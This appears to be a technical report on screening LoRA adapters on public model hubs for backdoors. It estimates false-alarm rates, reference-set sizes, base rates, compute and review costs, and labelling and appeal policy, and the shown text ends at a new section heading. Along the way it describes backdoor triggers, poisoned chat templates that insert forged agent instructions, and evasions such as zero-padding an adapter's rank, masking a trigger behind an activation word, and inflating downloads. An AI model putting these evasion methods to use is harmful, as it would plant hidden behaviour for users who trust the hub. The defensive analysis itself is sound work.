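Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms on 50 benign test adapters, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the false-alarm rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a screener needs about 30,000 benign adapters with no false alarms, or about 47,000 if one raises a false alarm. The same arithmetic applies to missed backdoors, so a check that catches all 50 backdoored adapters could still have a miss rate of up to 5.8%.

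The formulas assume that the references are independent draws from the same population as the adapters to be screened. Most published sets don't meet this assumption. The 400 benign calibration adapters in the three-model study come from eight datasets, and adapters trained on the same data with different seeds are likely to be similar. For screening an adapter that learned a ninth task, the set may be little more informative than eight independent references, and 1/(8 + 1) is 11%.

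### Building a reference set

Liu and Zhang used both main sources of benign adapters. Of their 200 references, 140 are public image adapters. They trained the other 60 themselves because few people publish adapters that change only the image model's text encoder. They grouped the references by whether the adapter changes the text encoder, the image-generating U-Net or both, and gave each group its own threshold.

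Public adapters are free and have the variety of real uploads, but the screener has to assume they are clean, usually because many people have used them without complaint. Popularity is weak evidence, since a backdoor causes no complaints if nobody types the trigger. Popular adapters may also differ from ordinary uploads. Liu and Zhang's 840 benign test adapters were popular too, so their false positive rate of 10.95% might not hold for obscure ones.

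Screeners who train the references themselves know what data went in and can match any base model or rank. But these adapters are more alike than public ones, which can put the threshold in the wrong place, as Liu and Zhang's results suggest. They trained 480 benign control adapters of the two kinds that change the U-Net. For those kinds, the references were presumably the 140 public adapters. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, about 48 of the 480 controls should have been flagged if they had scored like public adapters, but none were. A threshold taken from the controls would probably be lower and would flag more than 10% of public adapters.

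The text-encoder-only group has this weakness and is also small. If it consists of only the 60 self-trained adapters, the actual false positive rate of a 90th-percentile threshold could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%, even if public adapters scored the same way. The 840 adapters in the test probably included few public ones of this kind, so the overall false positive rate is weak evidence of the rate for them.

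The results above suggest grouping language adapters more finely, by base model, rank and the matrices that training changed. A screener can read all of these from the file, since A has r rows and the header lists every matrix by name, except that it takes the uploader's description to distinguish base models of the same shape.

An attacker can, however, change an adapter's apparent rank. Adding 16 rows of zeros to A and 16 columns of zeros to B turns a rank-16 adapter into a rank-32 one without changing BA. The backdoored rank-16 adapters scored at most 11.19 × 10⁻⁵ on Lelle's statistic, and the threshold for rank 32 would be 12.81 × 10⁻⁵, so all of them would pass. The screener should count the non-zero singular values of each update instead of relying on the matrix shapes. Padding with tiny non-zero entries instead of zeros would inflate a simple count, so ignoring singular values that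 are negligible compared with the largest is safer.

### When a reference adapter has a backdoor

If 1% of popular public adapters had a backdoor, a random selection of 140 would have a 76% chance of including at least one. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 13%. Nobody knows the actual rate. The effect of a backdoored reference adapter depends on how the screener sets the threshold.

A threshold set at the highest benign score is fragile because one mislabeled reference can raise it. If the highest-scoring of Lelle's 30 backdoored adapters had been included among the clean references by mistake, the threshold would have risen from 10.52 × 10⁻⁵ to 11.19 × 10⁻⁵, and the check would have missed the other 29.

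A percentile threshold degrades gradually as backdoored adapters enter the reference set. If 20 of 200 references exceed the threshold and ten of those 20 are backdoored, the other ten are 5.3% of the 190 benign references, which puts the threshold close to the benign 95th percentile. At that stricter setting, Liu and Zhang's check caught 708 backdoored adapters instead of 811. If all 20 were backdoored and scored above every benign reference, the threshold would be at the top of the benign range.

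The rule in the 20-number check also tolerates a few labelling mistakes. If one high-scoring adapter is mislabelled as benign, there is no longer a gap between benign and backdoored scores, and the rule instead picks the threshold with the largest difference between true and false positive rates. With about 80 benign adapters in the validation set, one error lowers that difference by little more than one percentage point, so the threshold would probably stay close to where it should be.

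A screener can reduce the risk by examining the highest-scoring references before using them, since these affect the threshold most. Discarding them automatically would set the threshold too low, because some will be unusual but benign adapters. If a platform refreshes its references from popular uploads, attackers can raise the threshold by publishing several backdoored adapters and inflating their download counts. Limiting the number of references from each account would make this harder.

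### How many groups on a hub are large enough

No hub appears to publish adapter counts by base model, rank and trained matrices, but the available totals allow a rough estimate. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* kept 958 LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct after filtering. If these were spread evenly over five ranks and three choices of trained matrices, each group would have about 64 adapters. A threshold set at a group's highest score would then flag 1.5% of benign adapters on average, with an upper bound of 4.6%. The real distribution is surely uneven, with most adapters in a few common settings and only a handful in many groups.

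A group needs 99 adapters for an average false positive rate of 1%. The most popular base models probably have a few groups of that size each, so Hugging Face as a whole has perhaps dozens. A rate below 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 adapters per group, far more than the 958 for Llama 3.1. Even 600,000 LoRAs on Hugging Face would fill at most 20 such groups, and the roughly 218,000 adapters on Civitai by January 2025 would fill at most seven. The actual number on each platform is probably much lower and could be zero.

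Platforms could easily replace these guesses with exact counts, because the header of a safetensors file lists the matrix names and shapes. They would need to remove duplicates first, since copies of one adapter count as a single reference.

### Screening with few or no references

Some checks give useful results without a threshold. The token scan ranks words, and its top five nearly always included a trigger token. This ranking needs no reference set if the adapter changes only the U-Net or only the text encoder. If the adapter changes both, Liu and Zhang use the references to decide which ranking to report, but a screener without references could look at all ten words from both lists. The ranking can't show whether an adapter is suspicious, since every adapter has five highest-scoring tokens.

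For a language classifier, the phrase list is a reasonable choice when few clean adapters exist for the base model. The screener can start with the published thresholds, then train a few clean adapters for the same task to confirm that they score below those thresholds.

If a weight check is the only option, the screener can get more references by merging similar groups, such as adapters for the same base model at ranks 8, 16 and 32. Norm scores differ too much across ranks to share a threshold, so the merged group needs a statistic that doesn't depend on the size of the update, such as entropy or kurtosis. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that separation at layer 21 varied only modestly with rank, but they don't report applying a classifier from one rank to another, so a merged group would need its own test.

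The remaining option is to use the scores only to decide which adapters to examine first. This doesn't require an estimate of the false positive rate, and it works as long as backdoored adapters tend to score higher than benign ones. On a base model like Qwen 2.5 7B, where Lelle's norm statistic ranks adapters only slightly better than chance, it would save the reviewer little work.

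## False alarms among ordinary adapters

Nearly every adapter a platform screens will be benign, so how far a flag can be trusted depends largely on the false positive rate. Liu and Zhang give the most realistic figures, because they measured the false alarms of TokenScanner, their token scan for image adapters, on 840 public adapters.

### Ten backdoors among 100,000 adapters

Suppose that a platform hosts 100,000 adapters and that 10 of them are backdoored, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. With the published rates, a true positive rate of 96.55% and a false positive rate of 10.95%, the scan would flag

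10 × 0.9655 ≈ 9.7 backdoored adapters, and

99,990 × 0.1095 ≈ 10,950 benign ones.

Precision is 9.7 / (9.7 + 10,950), or about 0.09%. A reviewer would find one backdoor in roughly every 1,100 flagged adapters.

Liu and Zhang's stricter threshold has a true positive rate of 84.29% and a false positive rate of 5.24%. It would flag about 5,240 benign adapters and 8 backdoored ones, for a precision of 0.16%. Halving the false alarms doesn't quite double the precision, because the stricter threshold also misses more backdoors.

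For any base rate b, true positive rate T and false positive rate F,

precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F).

Half of all flags are right when bT = (1 − b)F, which gives

F = T × b / (1 − b).

If 1 in 10,000 adapters is backdoored (b) and a check catches 96.55% of them (T), its false positive rate (F) must be about 0.0097%, or 1 in 10,400, for half its flags to be right. Even a check that caught every backdoor would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. So when backdoors are rare, half the flags can be right only if the false positive rate is no higher than about the base rate. TokenScanner's false positive rate is about 1,100 times too high at the published threshold and about 620 times too high at the stricter one.

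The table repeats the calculation for a base rate of 1 in 100.

| Backdoored, out of 100,000 | Threshold | Backdoored flagged | Benign flagged | Precision | False positive rate at which half the flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Published | 9.7 | 10,950 | 0.09% | 1 in 10,400 |
| 10 | Stricter | 8.4 | 5,240 | 0.16% | 1 in 11,900 |
| 1,000 | Published | 966 | 10,840 | 8.2% | 1 in 103 |
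| 1,000 | Stricter | 843 | 5,190 | 14% | 1 in 117 |

Even if one adapter in a hundred were backdoored, at least six flags in seven would be wrong. By comparison, Hugging Face's "unsafe" pickle labels have a precision of up to 4%, based on the false alarms JFrog counted. That is about 40 times what TokenScanner's precision would be if one adapter in 10,000 were backdoored.

Whatever the base rate, a flag still multiplies the odds that an adapter is backdoored by T/F, which is 8.8 at the published threshold and 16 at the stricter one. In the first example, the roughly 89,000 adapters that pass the scan would include 0.3 backdoored ones on average. The scan narrows the search to about a ninth of the collection, but a flag alone doesn't establish that an adapter is backdoored.

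A check that raised no false alarms in testing may still raise many when it screens a large number of adapters. The 20-number weight check for language models flagged none of 150 benign test adapters across three model families, but with that sample size, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2%. At that rate, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms in 100,000 adapters, and its precision would be 0.5%.

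### What is known about the real base rate

A non-exhaustive search of the web, research papers and news coverage turned up no documented case of a backdoored adapter on a public hub. In all the malicious uploads it did turn up, the harmful part was in code or text outside the trained weights.

The case closest to a backdoor dates from November 2026. According to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a security specialist named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. The attackers used GGUF files, which hold both weights and a chat template, the text that the software wraps around each message before passing it to the model. In the campaign that Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers added a Windows program to the end of the file and changed the template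 so that every reply began with a command that would extract and run the program.

The other three repositories behaved more like backdoored models. 黃 explains in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, written for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, that their templates reacted only when the user's message contained certain words. The template then inserted a forged system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Until those words came up, the model would have seemed normal to a user. But the trigger was in readable text, so a program could find it without running the model, and Düzgün has published a program that does this. Hugging Face has removed all five repositories.

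Five in 3.27 million repositories is 1 in 654,000, but most repositories contain no GGUF file. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the software company Splunk, counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Five in that number is about 1 in 31,000. Neither rate includes backdoors in weights, which Düzgün's search didn't cover.

Hodgkinson had looked for this kind of attack in the GGUF collection. After he removed duplicates, roughly 50 distinct chat templates worth reading remained, all harmless. He concluded that template poisoning was "plausible but currently unexploited", which was out of date before the end of the year. According to 黃, one attacker first published clean models, let people download them, and changed the templates on 26 November. A base rate measured at upload would have missed the changed templates.

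*Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, an Ars Technica story reposted by l33tdawg (2024), reported that JFrog had found roughly 100 submissions that ran hidden code when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept by researchers or curious users. After HiddenLayer uncovered a fake OpenAI privacy filter in May 2026, investigators found six more repositories with a similar script, according to *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026).

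Public examples of backdoors in weights come from researchers. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open model write code with a serious security flaw (Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*). Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft changed ten neurons in a model with eight billion weights so that, when a server returned a "connection refused" error, the model would issue a command to download and run a script (TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*). Neither experiment involved an upload to catch unsuspecting users, but both suggest that making backdoored weights isn't hard enough to keep them off the hubs.

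The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that backdoored adapters are rare, because hardly anybody is looking for them. Attackers may also prefer malicious code because it gives them the victim's passwords directly.

TokenScanner's results on public adapters don't show how common backdoors are either. Liu and Zhang treated all 840 adapters as benign and don't report trying the suspected trigger words on the 92 that the scan flagged. If none were backdoored, a threshold designed to flag 10% would flag 84 on average. If 1 in 100 were backdoored, it would flag about 91. Chance alone moves the count by about nine either way, so 92 flags are compatible with both rates, and every row in the table above remains possible. Showing that the base rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require examining about 30,000 randomly chosen adapters thoroughly and finding no backdoor.

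### Why benign adapters vary so much

A check that compares adapters with a reference set tends to flag any unusual adapter, whatever the reason. The scores depend on the publisher's choice of task, rank, base model and length of training. Lelle's experiments with rank and base model showed that both can affect the scores more than a backdoor does.

**Narrow tasks.** Training an adapter on one simple, harmless task, such as answering in a fixed format or sorting messages into two groups, might concentrate its update in a few channels. The 20-number check treats that concentration as a sign of a backdoor, so such an adapter could look suspicious. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, the earlier version of that work, describes benign adaptation as generally more complex than a backdoor, which may be true of its own benign adapters. The 50 in its test set were trained on general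 instruction following (Alpaca and Dolly), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and reading comprehension (SQuADv2). The calibration set also included GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that mostly ask for a label, but the test set did not.

**Training length.** A LoRA update normally starts at zero and grows during training. Lelle trained every adapter at the same learning rate for at most 200 steps of 16 examples, or about six passes through the 546 prompts. The clean rank-16 adapters had such similar scores on the norm statistic that raising a mid-range score by only 1.4% would put it over the threshold. A clean adapter that another developer trained for 400 steps could easily cross it.

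The size of the training set also affects the token scan, which is why Liu and Zhang preferred a ratio over the highest token score. The ratio reduced the number of public adapters flagged from 104 (12.38%) to 92 (10.95%), which leaves most of the false alarms unexplained.

Users often combine two adapters by adding their updates. If the updates are unrelated and of equal size, the norm of the sum is √2 times the norm of either, an increase of 41%. Averaging them instead lowers the norm by 29%. Lelle's poisoned examples enlarged the MLP updates by only 2% to 3%, so an ordinary merge could change a norm statistic over ten times as much as a backdoor does. A platform can't simply exempt merged adapters, because an attacker can merge a backdoor into a popular adapter without further training, as *LoRATK* (2025) warns.

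Some developers shrink an adapter by pruning its weakest channels, which can move its statistics in the direction that the 20-number check associates with backdoors. For example, in a made-up update with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the strongest channel's share of the total is 0.50 and the entropy is 1.21. Removing the two weakest channels raises the share to 0.67 and lowers the entropy to 0.64, but reduces the Frobenius norm by only 5%. The adapter would behave much as before.

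The papers on the 20-number check and TokenScanner do not report separate false positive rates for merged or pruned adapters. Testing both kinds would take little compute, since making them requires no new training.

### Activation words

Image adapters with an advertised activation word are particularly hard to screen, because the word recurs across the training prompts, as a trigger does, and so leaves the same kind of trace. The activation word may well leave the stronger trace, since an honest developer usually puts it in every training caption, while an attacker needs the trigger only in the poisoned ones.

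Liu and Zhang have some direct evidence of this from a variant of the scan that scores individual prompts instead of whole adapters. For each backdoored adapter, they took 1,000 benign prompts that included its honest activation word and set the threshold at the score that 95% of them fell below. They then tested 500 prompts with the trigger and 500 without. In the two versions of an attack called MasqLoRA, the variant caught only 69.0% and 75.6% of the prompts with the trigger, compared with at least 94.4% for the other 13 attack versions. Liu and Zhang attribute the lower rates mainly to the activation words, which raised the scores of benign prompts and so raised the threshold. If the threshold had ignored activation words, those higher scores would have caused false alarms instead.

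The overlap doesn't always occur. The benign prompts for the two versions of PoisonLoRA also contained activation words, but the variant still detected every prompt with the trigger, with a false positive rate of 1% or less.

In the scan of whole adapters, the reference set prevents many of these false alarms. Its public adapters presumably include many with activation words, so the threshold allows for one strong word. The scan flags a benign adapter only if its word stands out more than words do in about 90% of the reference adapters. This can happen, for example, when the developer trained for a long time on one character or chose an invented word that resembles few others.

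A strong activation word could also hide a trigger. Suppose an activation word and four similar tokens score 10 each in the U-Net and all other tokens score 1, for a ratio of 0.77. If a hidden trigger raised the scores of five of the other tokens to 6, the ratio would fall to 50/90, or 0.56, and the backdoored adapter would look less suspicious than the clean one.

If the screener left out the disclosed word and its close relatives before computing the ratio, the order in this example would reverse, with 0.25 for the honest adapter and 0.67 for the backdoored one. The screener would have to do the same for the reference adapters and know each adapter's activation word, which uploaders don't always record. An attacker could respond by choosing a trigger similar to the activation word, or by listing the trigger as a second activation word with an innocent description. Liu and Zhang didn't test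 this correction, but their uncorrected scan caught all 240 MasqLoRA adapters, so the masking may be less of a problem in practice than in the example.

Liu and Zhang don't break down TokenScanner's 92 false alarms by type of adapter or by highest-scoring word, so it is unknown how many come from activation words. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* doesn't identify the task of its one misclassified benign adapter either. For file scans, JFrog traced many of the false alarms to harmless uses of getattr. A similar study of the 92 image adapters would take little effort, because their download pages list the activation words and the scan already ranks the tokens. Anyone with both could check how often the top token is a word that the developer had disclosed.

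### Laboratory adapters and public ones

The false positive rate was 0% for the 20-number check and 10.95% for TokenScanner, but this doesn't show that the 20-number check is better, because the rates were measured with different thresholds and on different kinds of benign adapters.

Liu and Zhang set their threshold to flag about 10% of benign adapters, and they also tried two other settings:

| Share of references below the threshold | Expected false positive rate | Measured false positive rate | True positive rate |
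|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 14.52% | 96.67% |
| 90% | 10% | 10.95% | 96.55% |
| 95% | 5% | 5.24% | 84.29% |

The measured false alarm rates are close to the intended ones, which suggests that the 200 references represented the 840 test adapters well. So nearly all of the 10.95% resulted from the target that was chosen. As the last column shows, lowering the intended rate from 15% to 10% meant missing one more backdoored adapter out of 840, and lowering it from 10% to 5% meant missing another 103.

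The threshold for the 20-number check was above every benign validation score, so the expected false positive rate was near zero from the start. Nobody has published a test of whether benign and backdoored scores would still be separate on public adapters, which is the important question.

The choice of benign adapters can greatly affect the measured false positive rate. In TokenScanner's results, the same check with the same thresholds had a false positive rate of 11% on public adapters and zero on the 720 benign controls that Liu and Zhang trained.

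The benign adapters for the 20-number check were all laboratory adapters, and the classifier's training covered all four test tasks, so its 0% false-alarm rate is for familiar tasks. The earlier version, which used five numbers per adapter, misclassified one of its 50 benign test adapters and missed two of the 50 backdoored ones. Its reported accuracy of 97% comes from those 100 adapters, not from the full set of 500.

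The researchers could estimate the false alarm rate on unfamiliar tasks without new adapters. The calibration set has 50 benign adapters for each of eight datasets, so they could fit the classifier on the adapters from seven datasets, count the false alarms on those from the eighth, and repeat this for each dataset in turn. A rate near zero would justify more confidence in the check, but a test on public adapters would still be necessary because all eight groups share the same rank, layer and training program.

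TokenScanner's public test set is more realistic, though it covers only popular adapters for one image model family, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Attackers can also fake popularity. According to The Hacker News, the fake privacy filter reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and investigators suspect the attackers inflated both numbers.

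## A screening process for a platform: compute, review and labels

A platform can arrange the published checks by cost, so that the slow ones handle only the adapters that the fast ones have singled out. This gives a process with five stages:

1. Read the file's header to establish the format, base model, rank and trained matrices.
2. Run a cheap check on every adapter that has a reference set: a weight check for language adapters and the token scan for image adapters.
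3. Run a behavioural check on the adapters that stage 2 flags, on the most downloaded ones and on a random sample.
4. Send whatever still looks suspicious to a person.
5. Label, restrict or remove the adapter.

The parts exist separately, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

### Choices in the first three stages

A platform can read a header in milliseconds. If the matrices don't fit the base model named on the page, the platform can reject the upload or mark it as unchecked. Rejection suits new uploads, because the uploader is present and can correct a wrong name, but marking is better for existing adapters, since many of their uploaders will have left the site. The platform should calculate the rank from the singular values, because an uploader can alter both the matrix shapes and the configuration file that Lelle recommends reading.

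A loose threshold makes sense in stage 2, such as one that flags 10% of benign adapters, because a false alarm uses some computing time, while a backdoored adapter that passes will usually get no further examination. Lelle's norm statistic ranks adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B only slightly better than chance, so a platform would do better to skip it for that model and send those adapters straight to stage 3.

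A platform can check an adapter for several kinds of policy violation in one pass through its weights. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* describes a way to screen image adapters for child sexual abuse material without generating pictures. The method learns from benign adapters trained on faces of different apparent ages. A platform that already loads every file to look for backdoors could add a check like this with little extra compute.

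The behavioural check in stage 3 depends on the type of adapter. The platform can test a classifier with Lelle's phrase list and a text generator with Microsoft's scanner. For an image adapter, it can generate pictures using the five words that the token scan ranks highest. Popular adapters belong in this stage whatever their stage 2 score, because a missed backdoor in one of them reaches the most people. The random sample shows how many backdoors stage 2 misses, which the platform can't learn from flagged adapters.

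### Computing time for 100,000 adapters

Liu and Zhang's token scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds per adapter, so scanning 100,000 image adapters on one machine would take between 11 and 94 hours, excluding loading. Reading the files would add about three hours if they averaged 100 megabytes and the storage delivered one gigabyte per second.

Lelle gives no running time for the phrase list, so an estimate for language adapters needs some assumptions. The list produces 1,260 inputs per adapter. Suppose that each is 150 tokens long, including the instructions, and that the answer adds five tokens. A model needs about two operations per weight for each token, and a good graphics card might sustain ten trillion operations per second on this work. With a base model of 1.5 billion weights, one adapter takes

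1,260 × 155 × 3 billion ≈ 586 trillion operations, or about 59 seconds.

| Check | Time per adapter | 100,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Token scan, U-Net only | 0.4 seconds | 11 hours |
| Token scan with text encoder | 3.4 seconds | 94 hours |
| Norm statistic, one processor thread | under 1 second | under 28 hours |
| Phrase list, 1.5 billion weights | about 59 seconds | about 1,600 hours |
| Phrase list, 7 billion weights | about 4.6 minutes | about 7,600 hours |

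Sending only some adapters to the phrase list reduces the total. If stage 3 covered 10,000 flagged adapters and the 5,000 most downloaded ones, it would take about 240 hours for the smaller base model and 1,140 for the larger one.

By the estimate above, ten graphics cards could put all 100,000 adapters through the phrase list in a week if the base models are small. At a rental price of $2 per card per hour, this would cost about $3,300. For small base models, this is evidence against the argument by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues that running the model on test inputs is too slow for a whole hub. The more serious obstacle is that each kind of adapter needs its own test inputs, and the phrase list only works if the platform can recognise a wrong answer.

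### Review time

At the published threshold, TokenScanner would flag about 10,950 of 100,000 benign image adapters. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, reading the page and generating a few pictures, the review would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly one person's working year. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $91,000, while renting a graphics card for the scan would cost less than $200. Even at two minutes per flag, review would cost about $18,000 and remain the main expense.

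For language adapters, the difference between compute and review costs is smaller. Running the phrase list on 100,000 adapters for the 1.5-billion-weight model costs as much as 65 hours of review, enough to check about 390 flagged adapters. Compute therefore costs more than review only if fewer than 0.4% of adapters reach a reviewer. For the 7-billion-weight model, the threshold is about 1.8%.

New uploads continue to need scanning and review after the first pass. A site that receives 1,000 image adapters a day needs at most an hour to scan them, but if 10.95% are flagged, it has 110 flags to review, which takes 18 hours every day.

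The stricter published threshold would cut the review of the 100,000 adapters to about 870 hours, but it would catch 84% of backdoors instead of 97%. Generating pictures automatically looks like a better way to save time. Four pictures for each of five words, at two seconds per picture, would take about 120 hours of computing time for all 10,950 flagged adapters. A program could then clear the adapters whose pictures match their descriptions. If it cleared nine in ten, the reviewers would need about 180 hours.

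The program wouldn't need the exact trigger, since fragments of it usually work. But Liu and Zhang didn't measure how often a program could clear benign adapters, so the nine-in-ten figure is only an illustration.

### Flagging on either check or on both

Suppose two checks each catch 90% of backdoored adapters and flag 10% of benign ones. A platform that flags an adapter when either check does will catch more backdoors and raise more false alarms than with one check alone. Requiring both checks to flag it lowers both rates. The size of the change depends on how often the checks make mistakes on the same adapters.

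| | Independent checks | Rank correlation 0.74 | Identical checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag on either: backdoors caught | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Flag on either: benign flagged | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| Flag on both: backdoors caught | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| Flag on both: benign flagged | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Error rates multiply only in the "independent" column, where 0.1 × 0.1 gives 1%. The middle column assumes the two scores follow a joint bell curve within each group of adapters. With a correlation of 0.74, requiring both checks to flag an adapter leaves five times as many false alarms as multiplying the rates would give.

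Lelle measured a rank correlation of 0.74 between the phrase list's outlier gap and the norm statistic on 34 adapters. This doesn't show how often the two checks raise false alarms on the same benign adapter. Thirty of the adapters were backdoored, and more poisoned examples tended to raise both scores, so much of the correlation probably reflects attack strength. Measuring how often the false alarms overlap would take many benign adapters, and Lelle had only four.

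Lelle's combined detector flags an adapter if its outlier gap is above 0.025 or its norm statistic is above 1.052 × 10⁻⁴. When the phrase list contained no RFC citations, the two statistics based on the list together missed six backdoored adapters. The norm statistic caught all six, though the smallest margin was about 1% of the threshold, so a weight check can compensate for a poor phrase list. But the norm statistic separated all 34 adapters on its own, so we can't tell from this group whether the combination is better than the norm statistic alone.

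The claim that the combined detector separates clean and backdoored adapters perfectly also has a flaw. Without the RFC citations, one clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.028, so the rule as stated would flag it. With thresholds set from only four clean adapters, either check alone has a 20% chance of flagging the next clean one, and the combination has a 20% to 40% chance. Lelle also reports that on Qwen 2.5 7B the combination works no better than the phrase list alone.

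Most adapters reach a reviewer only if both stage 2 and stage 3 flag them. If stage 2 catches 60% of backdoors, the two stages together can't catch more than 60%, however good stage 3 is, except among the popular and randomly chosen adapters that skip stage 2. A sensible rule is to spend more computing on an adapter if either check flags it, since computing is cheap, and to send it to a reviewer only if both do.

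### Warning, delay or block

For file scans, Hugging Face warns visitors, while Arc en Ciel blocks every file that isn't marked CLEAN. Blocking is practical for Arc en Ciel because all 16,064 of its files passed. If those files were all image adapters and the site applied the same rule to the token scan, it would block about 1,760 of them, nearly all benign.

Blocking is therefore too severe for a weak signal. A public warning is less severe, but it would harm honest uploaders, and visitors would soon ignore it. The best response to a stage 2 flag on a new upload is a short delay before publication, which gives the platform time to run stage 3 and holds up an honest uploader for perhaps an hour. If the adapter is already public, a delay can't undo past downloads, so the platform can run stage 3 in the background and say nothing until it finishes.

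The response can become stronger with the evidence:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Stage 2 flag only | Delay a new upload; no public label |
| Stage 2 and stage 3 both flag | Remove from recommendations and send to a reviewer |
| Reviewer finds an undisclosed word that changes the output | Block downloads, notify the uploader and past downloaders |
| Uploader can't explain the word, or the output is plainly harmful | Remove the adapter and check the account's other uploads |

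A platform should label an adapter that passes "No backdoor found by checks on this date", because "safe" would be inaccurate. Adapters it hasn't checked should have their own label. Arc en Ciel does something similar for file checks, with separate statuses for unscanned files and failed scans.

### Adapters with no reference group

Many adapters have no reference group because their base model or rank is unusual. Blocking them would penalise anybody who experiments, and attackers would soon notice if the platform let them through unchecked. The platform could instead label them "not checked for backdoors" and use methods that don't compare one adapter with others.

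*LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares the adapted model's refusal direction with that of its trusted base model. The refusal direction is the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing a request. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, one clean adapter shifted this direction moderately at each layer, while five adapters with different backdoors shifted it much more. The method needs no trigger, and it also uses the direction to repair the adapter, so a platform could offer the repaired copy instead of blocking the original.

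A platform can't tell from one clean adapter how far ordinary training moves the refusal direction, so it would need several to flag adapters this way. This method might also miss a backdoor that only makes a classifier give the wrong label, because such a backdoor could leave refusals unchanged.

*LoRAScan* (2026) screens the prompts that users type instead of the adapter, and sets its threshold from clean prompts:

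1. Run the clean prompts through the adapter and score the response in each matrix that the adapter changes, looking for spikes in the output of A, the LoRA matrix that the input meets first.
2. Keep the share of matrices whose scores vary least across the clean prompts.
3. Combine the scores from those matrices into one score per prompt.
4. Set the threshold at the median clean score plus λ times the median distance from that median, where λ is a chosen constant.
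5. Reject any later prompt that scores above the threshold.

For example, if the median clean score were 2.0, the median distance 0.1 and λ 5, the threshold would be 2.5. This method suits a platform that runs adapters on its own servers, because only that platform sees the prompts. Liu and Zhang have a similar version of their scan for image adapters, which takes 0.00093 seconds per prompt. On 15 attack settings, including backdoors in complete models, it caught 95.91% of prompts that contained a trigger and flagged 3.65% of ordinary ones. That is about one ordinary prompt in 27, which is too many to refuse, but the platform could check the pictures from flagged prompts before showing them.

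### When to rescan

Hugging Face runs its malware scan at every commit, and a backdoor check should do the same, because an uploader can replace a clean file after it has gained a following. Four other events justify a new check:

- the platform adopts a better check or changes its reference set
- an adapter's downloads pass a set number
- a reviewer confirms a backdoor in another upload from the same account
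- someone reports the adapter

A platform that keeps the scores from its scans can make most threshold changes without rescanning. Storing twenty numbers for each of 100,000 language adapters takes about 8 megabytes, and storing one score per token for each of 100,000 image adapters takes about 20 gigabytes. A full rescan of the image adapters takes at most four days on one machine.

Review is again the limiting step, because a threshold at the 90th percentile flags about a tenth of benign adapters at every screening, including many that a reviewer has already cleared. The platform should store each decision with the file's hash and reopen it only if a new check finds a different suspicious word.

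### How an uploader can contest a flag

Existing moderation systems provide most of what this process needs. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, where other users can test the claim and the uploader can reply. For a suspected backdoor, however, a public discussion would also publicise weak evidence against somebody who is probably innocent. A private message to the uploader is better until a reviewer has confirmed the behaviour.

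GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* describes the code-hosting site's internal process for contesting decisions, in which users can ask for reinstatement or supply more information. GitHub restores content after the user removes the offending part and agrees to follow the rules, or after a successful appeal. For an adapter, the user would either upload a clean replacement, which the platform scans as a new file, or appeal by explaining the behaviour that led to the flag.

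ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party summary, describes how people can complain by email about Hugging Face's moderation decisions. According to the summary, EU users who are still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body.

An uploader can't prove that an adapter has no trigger, so the platform should produce the evidence. A reviewer can send the uploader the suspicious word and the resulting output, but not the score or the threshold. An honest uploader can often explain the word, for instance as a character's name, and add it to the adapter's page. An attacker learns little from this because they chose the trigger. A different reviewer should decide any appeal, and should remove the flag if nobody has reproduced the output.

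### Informed attackers and what to publish

The published detection rates mostly come from tests against attackers who did not try to evade the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume such an attacker and call robustness against informed attackers an open problem, though they expect that evading their check would make a backdoor less effective. Lelle assumes a fixed trigger and warns that attackers who know the common phrase lists could choose triggers outside them. Liu and Zhang report no test with an informed attacker.

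Sun and colleagues are an exception, reporting that PEFTGuard withstood several attacks adapted to evade it. This is encouraging, but they designed both the detector and the attacks, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

A platform therefore has a reason to keep its thresholds private. Attackers who know the exact threshold can adjust an adapter until it passes, while others must guess and may make the backdoor less reliable to be safe. Secrecy helps only partly, because the methods are public and anyone can estimate a 90th percentile from public adapters. An attacker can also upload test files and see which ones the platform stops. Delaying every new upload equally, whether or not stage 2 flags it, would make those tests less informative.

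There are also good reasons to publish. Users need the check's error rates to judge a "no backdoor found" label, and outside researchers need to examine the check to correct it. Confirmed cases would give the first real evidence of how common backdoored adapters are. The platform has a commercial reason not to publish, since a long list of false alarms or confirmed backdoors looks bad, and it could claim to be withholding the information for security.

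The platform could publish the kinds of checks it runs, the number of adapters it has scanned, flagged and removed, and the false positive rate on a random sample. It could keep the thresholds, reference adapters and test phrases private, and change the phrases regularly. It could also give outside researchers access to the private details under an agreement, so they can test the checks against an attacker who knows those details.

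### Signals that cost less than a scan

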